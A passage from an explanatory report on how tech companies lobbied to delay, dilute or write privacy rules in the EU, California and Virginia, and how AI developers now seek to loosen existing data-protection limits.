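An internal Google memo from July 2019 is unusually direct evidence that companies wanted this delay. US states suing Google over its advertising business quoted the memo, in which the company wrote that it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the regulation and had worked with other companies behind the scenes. Employees may exaggerate their success in such a memo. Governments also had their own reasons to disagree, especially over how long telecoms companies should keep records for the police.

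The delay let publishers and advertisers avoid what might have been eight years of stricter limits on tracking. The old directive still applies to companies, and it has covered messaging services since the end of 2020.

### California and Virginia, 2018 to 2021

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for a campaign to put a privacy law on California's November 2018 ballot, and the campaign collected more than 600,000 signatures. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the committee opposing it. Facebook stopped supporting the committee after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

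Mactaggart offered to withdraw his measure if legislators passed an acceptable law first. They passed the California Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June, the last day he could withdraw, with no votes against. Companies disliked the bill but preferred it to a ballot measure, which legislators would have found much harder to amend. The Act also allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches, whereas Mactaggart's measure would have let people sue over any violation.

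Business groups then sought amendments throughout 2019. Mactaggart responded with a second ballot measure, which voters approved in 2020. It created the state's privacy agency and made the law harder to weaken. But it also extended the exemption for public information, which had covered only government records, to anything in "widely distributed media". Without that change, AI developers would have a much weaker claim that California's law lets them scrape newspapers.

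The companies faced no such threat in Virginia. In 2021 the state passed an industry-friendly privacy law that Amazon had drafted, Reuters reported that November, based on company documents and interviews. Amazon had increased its political donations in the state tenfold over four years.

Virginia's privacy law lets residents see and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, but they can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the original version gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. Several other states later copied its main features, which gave companies a more favourable model than California's to recommend elsewhere.

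### New limits and old ones

| Case | Industry's effect on the rule | Were companies fighting limits already in force? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US online advertising | Delayed a law until the FTC stopped asking | No |
| US broadband | Blocked it, and proposed the method | Only one minor rule |
| GDPR | Diluted it slightly | Partly |
| ePrivacy Regulation | Helped delay it until the Commission gave up | Yes, at first |
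| California | Diluted it | No |
| Virginia | Wrote it | No |

Earlier companies mostly fought new limits, while AI developers also want to change limits that already apply to them. This contrast fits the American cases best, but on US privacy law AI developers mostly oppose new rules, as the advertising networks did.

The contrast doesn't hold in Europe, which has had general data-protection law since 1995. EDRi complained in 2013 that many corporate lobbyists wanted to weaken existing standards as well as prevent better ones. Weakening protection for pseudonymous data or repealing the 2002 directive, for example, would have loosened rules that companies already had to follow.

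The European Commission's proposals have changed more than the companies' requests have. In 2012 and 2017 the Commission proposed stricter rules, which lobbyists worked to weaken or stall. In 2025 it proposed looser ones, including a narrower definition of personal data much like the one lobbyists had sought in 2013. Delay used to help companies by holding off stricter rules, but delaying the 2025 proposal keeps in place the limits that AI developers want to change.
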